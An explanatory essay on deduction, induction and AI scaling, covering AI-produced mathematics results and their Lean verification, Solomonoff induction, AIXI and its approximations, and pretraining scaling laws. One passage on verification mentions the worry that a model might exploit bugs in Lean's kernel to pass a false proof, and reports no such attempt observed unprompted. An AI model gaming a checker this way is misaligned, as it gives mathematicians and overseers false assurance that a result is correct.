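Here P(x) is the probability that the program assigns to the data x. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that time limit could extract. The second term is the randomness that remains. A photograph of an animal contains both structure and randomness. Shuffling its pixels destroys nearly all the structure and leaves randomness, which an observer can neither predict nor learn from.

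A limit on computing time changes how much an observer can learn from a deduction. A short program could predict every move of perfect chess by searching the whole tree of possible games, so for an observer with unlimited compute, a record of perfect games contains little beyond the rules. But that search would never finish. A program that predicts the moves in a realistic time has to contain knowledge about pawn structures, attacks on the king and endgames, so it must be much longer than the rules. A computer can therefore produce data with more learnable structure than the rules by working through their consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in 2017 by learning only from the rules and games against itself.

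The critic is still right that the rules leave the same possibilities open as before, but the consequences are a real gain for anyone who couldn't have worked them out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also warns that more structure in the data does not guarantee better performance on a different task. Effort alone doesn't make a deduction useful, either. For example, the product of two random hundred-digit numbers takes work to compute and will be new to whoever computes it, but it is almost certainly useless.

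### The results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal model reported solutions or partial results for 372 open problems in mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which the same paper prices very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than 24 hours because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A further 14 needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics.

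One of the manuscripts concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859. The places where this function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out real parts below 1/8.

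As a result, the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the new bound limits the error to around 10²¹. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to around 10¹².

In another manuscript, the model settled a version of a question that David Hilbert asked in 1900. It proved that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. This limit on what algorithms can do was previously unknown, and the model, itself an algorithm, discovered it by deduction.

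On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem that SAT solvers tackle. In 3-SAT, each condition involves at most three true-or-false variables. For n variables, the best algorithms had reduced the number of steps from 2ⁿ to about 1.3ⁿ. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 1. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and Lean checked the proof. An internal model at Anthropic also found such an algorithm.

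Computer scientists had believed the hypothesis largely by induction from decades of failed attempts to find a faster algorithm, and a deduction overturned it. The discovery doesn't necessarily make solvers faster in practice. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but with a million variables the number of steps would still have about 15,000 digits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the same release included a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn round, and people had proved it only in up to three dimensions.

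On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which are spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean has checked the main result.

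To measure the pace, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. The ranking favours problems with famous names, so it may be a poor guide to the ordinary questions that fill most research papers. The model's success rate of one in eleven on OpenAI's list also suggests that it still could not solve many problems.

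The figures don't support the explanation that computers are merely good at finding counterexamples because they can test a huge number of candidates quickly. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues likewise count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October problems (21%). Most of the other results are general proofs, which no amount of testing examples could provide.

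### How a model and a proof assistant divide the work

Suppose a model has to prove in Lean that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It might start by rewriting the expression as n(n + 1). Lean checks that the two are equal and displays the remaining goal, which is to prove that the product is even. The model then splits the proof into cases for even and odd n, and Lean displays a goal for each. In both cases, the model cites the fact that a product with an even factor is even, which it takes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. If the model leaves out the odd case or cites a fact that doesn't exist, Lean returns an error and the model can try something else.

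Once no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the complete proof against the basic rules of Lean's logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the literal, rigid kernel with the statistical models whose work it checks. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. Developers can also use Lean in reinforcement learning, rewarding a model whenever its proof is accepted.

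The day after Alpöge published his proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on the basis of four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
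4. Several independent checkers accepted the raw proof.

One of those checkers was only a few months old. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, and people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he has never seen a model try this without being told to. He still wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The guarantee holds only if set theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem nobody can prove that without assuming something stronger. Mathematicians already rely on set theory, so the extra risk for them is small.

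Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the Lean code still contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

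A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atomic nuclei, is also about what a statement means, so more checking of the code would not settle it. OpenAI's model proved that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties.

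Deduction therefore makes these results certain, but deduction alone would not have found them. In principle, a program could find any Lean proof by trying every possible text in order of length. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon shortened the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, and then to 76,000. Even if there were only two choices for each line of the shortest version, a blind search would face 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible proofs, a number with almost 23,000 digits. The information needed to find the right one comes from training on earlier mathematics, from experience of which steps tend to work, and in this case partly from Alpöge.

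In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's at chess, picturing a proof as one path through a vast tree of arguments and the model as a searcher that can cover every field of mathematics at once. The tree is a good picture, but the comparison with brute force fits the October results badly. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Deep Blue examined more chess positions than that in a single second. A system that reaches a research result with so few tokens must be choosing its steps very well, and it learned to choose them by induction.

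### Did the proofs introduce new concepts?

A critic might still object that the models only recombined concepts that people had already invented. Formally, deduction can do without a new concept that is defined using older ones, because replacing the term with its definition throughout a proof leaves a valid proof from the same axioms. But the new proof may be far longer. Logicians showed in the 1970s that removing the intermediate lemmas from a proof can lengthen it by more than any fixed number of exponentials. A reasoner with limited compute may therefore find a proof only if it has the right concept or lemma.

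Many mathematicians expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require a new idea. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas. According to Zador, Tao still thought in October that the problem was beyond current AI, and he suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

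The October result about the zeta function seems to contain little that is conceptually new. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who recognised many ideas that people had "toyed with" but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. The result's manuscript does contain a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

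Other mathematicians saw more originality in the October manuscripts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite techniques in solutions to two completely different problems, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. Recognising that an old technique works somewhere unexpected is creative by the ordinary standards of mathematics, but it doesn't require a new concept.

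The Riemann proof is harder to assess. A similar theorem about polynomials has a known proof that uses repeated roots, as when x = 1 solves (x − 1)³ = 0 three times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. In his announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and choosing the real setting that corresponded to it. Claude then went well beyond him by proposing a long chain of theta lifts to imitate repeated roots. Theta lifts are an existing operation that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

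Zador's map of the proof fits Tao's second possibility, a new connection. He had software sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. Zador is not a mathematician and warns that the analysis was automated. A proof of 17 million lines will also tend to involve more fields than a short one, whatever its ideas.

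Keating thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the October result. His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was conceptual theory-building. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but didn't know what it was. Until they do, they can't use it to settle whether there is an abstraction barrier, a limit that would prevent systems trained on human concepts from forming fundamentally new ones.

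Mathematics is also unusual because people choose its premises, whereas the premises of physics are among the things people want to discover. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and argues that physics is partly protected from AI because experiments have to decide between theories. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but the argument about experiments is sound. If two theories of gravity are both consistent, we can deduce what each predicts, but somebody still has to observe which prediction comes true.

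## What could an ideal inductive reasoner with unlimited computing power do?

Physicists cannot deduce the laws of nature from axioms, so they have to infer them from observations. In the early 1960s, Solomonoff worked out the best possible way to make such inferences with unlimited computing power. His method, Solomonoff induction, is the strongest theoretical support for the inductive version of the scaling argument. Its hypothesis class, the set of explanations it can consider, contains every explanation that a computer program can express.

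### Every program is a hypothesis

The data arrive as a string of bits, which could encode text, star positions or the colours of balls from an urn, and the task is to predict the next bit. Any program that prints bits counts as a hypothesis about where the data come from. The method has four steps:

1. Give every program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
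2. Run all the programs and discard those whose output contradicts the data.
3. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that are left.
4. When the bit arrives, discard the programs that got it wrong, and vote again.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101. The program "print 0 forever" may be only 6 bits long, but it got the second bit wrong and was ruled out. Suppose only two programs remain, "repeat 01 forever" at 10 bits and "print 01 four times, then 1 forever" at 15. The first has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the second, so the method predicts a 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is a 1 instead, that rules out the first program and leaves only the second.

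In symbols, the weight behind a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs with surplus bits at the end. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). M(x) is also the probability that a computer will print x first if someone writes its program by tossing a coin for each bit.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the preference for short programs from treating all bit strings equally. Suppose every 20-bit string has the same weight. The bits that follow a 10-bit program have no effect, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings that begin with it act as the same program. Only 2⁵ = 32 strings begin with a given 15-bit program, so the shorter program again has 32 times the weight. They regard this as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations,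 although a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another.

A reasoner that considers a narrower class of hypotheses can miss conclusions that seem obvious. For an urn with countless balls, the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every proportion of red balls as equally likely at the start. The probability that 100% of the balls are red is then zero, and it stays at zero however many red balls are drawn. In Solomonoff induction, "always red" is one of the shortest programs, so it starts with substantial weight and soon dominates the predictions.

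The class also contains patterns that counting frequencies would not reveal. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a string made of every 74th digit of π, which a person would find very hard to recognise. A fairly short program prints the string, so Solomonoff induction would eventually predict digits of it that are not in the data. This ideal form of induction can therefore yield more than the data already contain, despite the complaint that induction cannot.

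With unlimited compute, the ideal reasoner also never has to do the creative part of abduction, which is coming up with a new hypothesis. Johannes Kepler had to think of replacing the planets' circular orbits with ellipses, but Solomonoff's list already includes a program for elliptical orbits, so the reasoner only needs data that favour that program over its rivals.

The method makes some odd predictions. After a long run of 1s, it assigns a slightly higher probability to an exception at a round number such as one million than to one at 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny. This is because a program that produces the exception at a round number is shorter.

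### A limit on total error

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the errors of this method have a finite total. Let μ be the true process behind the data, which may involve chance, and let K(μ) be its Kolmogorov complexity, here the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 0, and square it. For bits, *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* gives this limit on the expected sum over all time:

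Σ E[(M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))²] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 / 2

plus a constant that is the same for every μ. For a world that a 100-bit program describes, the limit is 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 35.

The proof starts from the true hypothesis's weight in the mixture, which is about 2^(−100). The mixture therefore gives any stretch of data at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, so the natural logarithm of the mixture's probability is never more than 69.3 (100 bits) below that of the true hypothesis. A prediction that misses the true probability by d adds at least 2d² to this gap on average, so the expected sum of all the d² cannot exceed half of 69.3, or about 34.7.

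For comparison, someone who always answers "50%" in a world without chance adds 0.25 to their total error with every bit and reaches 35 after 140 bits. Solomonoff induction's total stays below 35 (give or take the constant) even after a trillion bits. In such a world, each wrong vote eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the other programs can outvote a true program of 100 bits at most 100 times.

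A hundred bits is only about twelve typed characters, and any realistic world would need far more. But even for a million bits the limit is finite, at about 347,000. The theorem requires only that some program can compute the true probabilities, so the world doesn't have to be stable or repetitive. Most physicists would accept that our world meets this condition, though Penrose has suggested that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can simulate.

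### Adding actions and rewards

Even a perfect predictor does not choose actions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) observes that unlimited compute would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a program that drives a car, because somebody first has to define the problem. With AIXI, the ideal agent he introduced in 2000, Hutter proposes a way to define the problem of intelligence as a whole.

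At each step, the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A hypothesis is now a program that reads the agent's actions and prints the observations and rewards that follow. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the formula for the action a at step t. With n for the last step the agent plans for, o for observations and r for rewards, it is:

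aₜ = argmax[aₜ] Σ[oₜ, rₜ] … max[aₙ] Σ[oₙ, rₙ] (rₜ + … + rₙ) · Σ[q] 2^(−length(q))

The square brackets show what each operation ranges over, and q stands for every program that fits the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards.

The formula is easier to read from the right. For each possible future, AIXI adds up the weights of all programs that agree with the past and would produce that future, then multiplies the sum by the total reward in that future. It then works backwards from the last step to the current one, averaging over what the environment might return and picking the best action at each step.

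Veness and colleagues used a test problem that shows why looking ahead matters. One door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. An agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the gold, loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. An agent that knows these rules but hasn't listened would lose 45 points on average by opening a door. After listening once, it would still lose 6.5 on average. If it listens twice and hears the same answer, it can be 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door gains 6.7 on average. AIXI would therefore listen first, without any built-in curiosity, because its plan accounts for what it expects to learn.

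### What "optimal" means

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, the sum covers every computable environment μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale with a fixed maximum. An agent's intelligence is its average success over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting more. An environment of 10 bits counts 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times as much as one of 100 bits. Failing at one complicated task, such as running a hospital, would hardly change an agent's score. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only as an informal guide, and they acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to usefulness in ours.

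AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest possible score on this measure, meaning that no other agent can expect more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Another agent may well do better in any given environment. A specialised program could beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, and a three-year-old would be better at naming animals than a newly started AIXI, which knows nothing. AIXI is a learning algorithm, as Genewein and colleagues point out. A fair comparison with a trained language model would have to give AIXI the same training data first.

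The guarantee for AIXI is much weaker than the one for prediction, which holds in every computable world separately. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicts, but an agent may never see what would have followed from an action it didn't take. For example, a world could have two doors, one leading to rewards forever and the other to none, with no way back and no clue to which is which. Another world could be identical except that the doors are swapped. An agent that is certain to succeed in one of these worlds must fail in the other, however much computing power it has.

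Hutter also claimed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every possible agent has this property, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. The remaining optimality result is that AIXI gets the top score on a measure that uses AIXI's own weights. This is true more or less by definition, so the error limit for prediction is more informative.

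### No computer can run it

"Unlimited computing power" has to mean more here than a very large computer. To take the vote, the method needs to know which programs will print another bit. One of them might print the data so far, search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, and print a 1 if it finds one. Nobody can count that program's vote without settling the conjecture. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish, so no finite amount of computing yields the exact value of M.

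A computer can approach M from below. It runs all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adds a program's weight to a running total whenever that program's output matches the data. The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing, since a short program with a large weight might print its first bit only after a trillion years. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) classifies M as enumerable but not estimable. AIXI has the same problem because it uses M in every step of its planning.

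### The agent is missing from its own world

Because AIXI is incomputable and all of its hypotheses are computable, none of them can describe AIXI itself. It reasons as if it were outside the world, sending actions and receiving observations and rewards. It could learn that actions that damage its hardware tend to bring low rewards, but it has no hypothesis in which that hardware produces its reasoning.

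For the same reason, one AIXI agent cannot correctly model another, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply when two of them meet. Computable agents have a similar problem. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each tries to predict the other by simulating them, the first has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

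Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the theory to agents that are part of their world. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. To avoid the endless simulation, they use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described in 2015. The oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle, and it may answer at random when any definite answer would make itself wrong. In the coin game, it can give each side a 50% chance.

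Meulemans and colleagues use this device to prove that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, even when that universe contains other agents of the same type. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. When it holds, the agents' predictions of each other converge to the truth.

Embedded agents also behave differently from AIXI. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Classical game theory recommends betrayal even against an exact copy of oneself. An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that such reasoning follows from the preference for short programs, because a universe containing two copies of one agent takes fewer bits to describe than a universe with two unrelated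 agents. Many decision theorists would object that a choice cannot influence a copy that decides separately. The general theorem also doesn't guarantee cooperation. It shows only that each agent ends up acting nearly as well as possible given its own beliefs.

The extension removes a logical gap in the theory but doesn't bring anyone closer to building the agent, because no computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly.

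### What approximations cost

The direct way to make AIXI computable is to limit the length and running time of its programs. Hutter did this with an agent called AIXItl, which considers programs of up to l bits and runs each for t steps before every action. It follows the program with the highest estimate of future reward, but only counts programs that are proven not to overestimate, so even this approximation to ideal induction relies on deduction.

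Choosing one action takes time on the order of t · 2^l. There are about 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, so a machine that ran a billion billion programs per second would need roughly 40,000 years per action. Each further bit doubles the time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If all of it went into this search, the maximum program length would increase by 3.3 bits in one year and by 33 bits, or about four typed characters, in ten years.

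Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation by shrinking both halves of AIXI. For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from how often a 1 has followed the same recent bits before. The agent mixes all trees up to a fixed depth and gives smaller trees more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. For planning, it samples a limited number of possible futures, from 250 to 25,000 per action in the games below, instead of examining them all. On a workstation with eight processor cores, it came close to optimal play in eight small games:

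| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Maze with cheese | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Grid with 16 cells | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Tiger, starting on a chair | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

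The same program learned all eight tasks without being given the rules of any of them. It learned slowly, though, taking half a million steps to learn to beat a tic-tac-toe opponent that moved at random.

The researchers also tried a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only what was near it or in a straight line down a corridor. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more search. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after a power pill had made them vulnerable.

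More search could not have removed all the agent's weaknesses. In Pac-Man, the trees it used for prediction covered only about the last 96 bits, and each step took up 26 bits, so its predictions depended on roughly its last four moves. It could not have learned a rule involving something twenty moves earlier, however long it trained or searched. The digits of π would also have looked random to it.

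### Where more compute helps

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, use this theory to argue that compute alone could in principle turn an AGI into a superintelligence. If learning is a search through hypotheses and planning is a search through possible futures, an open-ended search improves with more compute, and the approximations to AIXI would approach the ideal. In practice, they argue, brute-force search requires an infeasible amount of compute long before it produces interesting results, even in chess.

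How well a learner predicts therefore depends mostly on its prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. The mathematics of Solomonoff induction shows how much a good prior helps. In another of Rathmanner and Hutter's examples, the data consist of one complicated image, a million bits long, that repeats forever. At the start, the limit on total error is proportional to a million bits. Once the image has appeared, a very short program, "repeat that", can predict the rest, so the limit on total future error drops to almost nothing. In general, the limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the world to someone who already knows the earlier data. A system that has read millions of books might therefore need few further bits to describe a new problem.

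This also suggests that developers can avoid searching through the 10³⁰ programs for every prediction by training a neural network to imitate the result of the search. In principle, they could run a vast number of random programs and train the network to predict their output, so that its predictions approach Solomonoff's as the network and the training data grow. Genewein and colleagues cite work from 2024 on this idea and suggest that pretraining on internet text can count as a rough version of it, because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. They also cite papers from 2023 and 2026 showing that the predictor could do most of AIXI's planning.

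They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The theory assumes that a network can represent the right programs and that training will find them, but nobody has proved either for real networks. The theory also came mostly after the fact, and Genewein and colleagues concede that research on universal AI has not been the main driver of modern systems.

A strong prior speeds up learning by ruling out hypotheses or making them very unlikely, but if it rules out the true one, more compute cannot bring it back. The context trees in Pac-Man are an extreme case. Genewein and colleagues conclude that scaling any one design will bring diminishing returns and that further progress will then need new ideas.

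They make one exception, for the case where individual systems stop improving at around human level. Growing compute could still run millions of copies, which together might outperform any human organisation. Premise 3 of the scaling argument would then hold without any single system becoming a genius. Unlike the error limit, this possibility isn't supported by a theorem. Many copies of one system may share the same blind spots, and Genewein and colleagues leave open which kinds of problem a group of copies could solve better than one.

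## Do today's learned models keep improving with more computing power?

Developers of language models train a neural network instead of searching through programs one at a time, as AIXItl would. The network's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, start out random. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts each parameter slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens. It is large-scale induction, because the developers fit the network to training text in the hope that it will also predict new text.

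### Prediction as compression

The usual score for these predictions is the loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

The loss also measures how well a model can compress text, so any reduction in loss shortens the compressed file by a corresponding amount. Arithmetic coding can store each token in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A thousand tokens take about 2,000 bits if the model gives each correct token a probability of 1/4, and about 1,000 bits if it gives each a probability of 1/2. To recover the text, the receiver runs the same model and uses the stored bits to pick out the actual token at each step.

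Compression matters for intelligence because a general procedure often takes up less space than a list of cases. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. A network could store the product of every pair, but a method for multiplying would be far smaller and would also work on pairs missing from its training text. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) treats compression as the common principle behind most ways of learning from data.

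According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team behind that model thought of pretraining in the same way and linked it to Solomonoff induction. The goal is the same, but Solomonoff's method keeps every program that still fits the data, whereas training produces a single network. His method also has an explicit preference for short programs, while nobody can write down the network's prior, which is implicit in its design and training procedure. His limit on total error doesn't apply to the trained network either.

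A network also does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it predicts. If it must answer immediately, it can't calculate the billionth digit of π, however much text it was trained on, whereas the ideal reasoner could. Pretraining is therefore only loosely a bounded approximation of the ideal reasoner, because it has the same objective but none of the guarantees.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss of such networks depends on compute, C. Over more than seven orders of magnitude, they found a power law:

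L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11% whatever the starting point.

Taken literally, the formula implies that the loss eventually approaches zero. That can't happen, because no reader could be certain of every next word. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

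L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and the third is the penalty for finite data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can increase one only by reducing the other.

The 2020 work had suggested using most extra compute for bigger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing size and data equally, and tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used about the same compute, but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

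Returns diminish under the same formula. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split equally between enlarging the network and adding data, would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, and another tenfold increase would lower it to 1.81. If the data stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network couldn't get below 1.85, which is why developers worry about running out of human text.

Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but they expect an eventual plateau and point to cases where simple laws fail. The laws also predict only a model's loss, not whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can write a legal brief.

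### The record up to late 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* measures them on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results when the company upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76. That model would compress the same text into 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5 would. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

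Most of the improvement is recent. The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. A scaling law with a floor instead predicts that each year's drop will be smaller than the last if the method stays the same and compute grows at a steady rate.

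One explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. OpenAI similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. If OpenAI was catching up, the steep trend may not continue.

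The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons. However, Anthropic's models show a similar, less pronounced pattern on different data. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A Chinese account of his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures. The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in mid-2024, then stayed there for three models. It reached 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 with an unreleased model of November 2026. These numbers aren't comparable with OpenAI's, but two companies are unlikely to have made the same measurement error on different texts.

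### More compute or better algorithms?

Scaling strictly means adding compute while keeping the method broadly the same, but the companies have also changed their methods. Genewein and colleagues split the yearly growth of effective compute into three factors: 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The first two multiply physical compute by 3.75 a year, so algorithms contribute almost as much as hardware and money combined. The factor of three comes from measuring how much less calculation a newer method needs to match an old result, such as the accuracy of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. One estimate of this factor for recent models is six.

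Anthropic's models support the same conclusion. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any training run.

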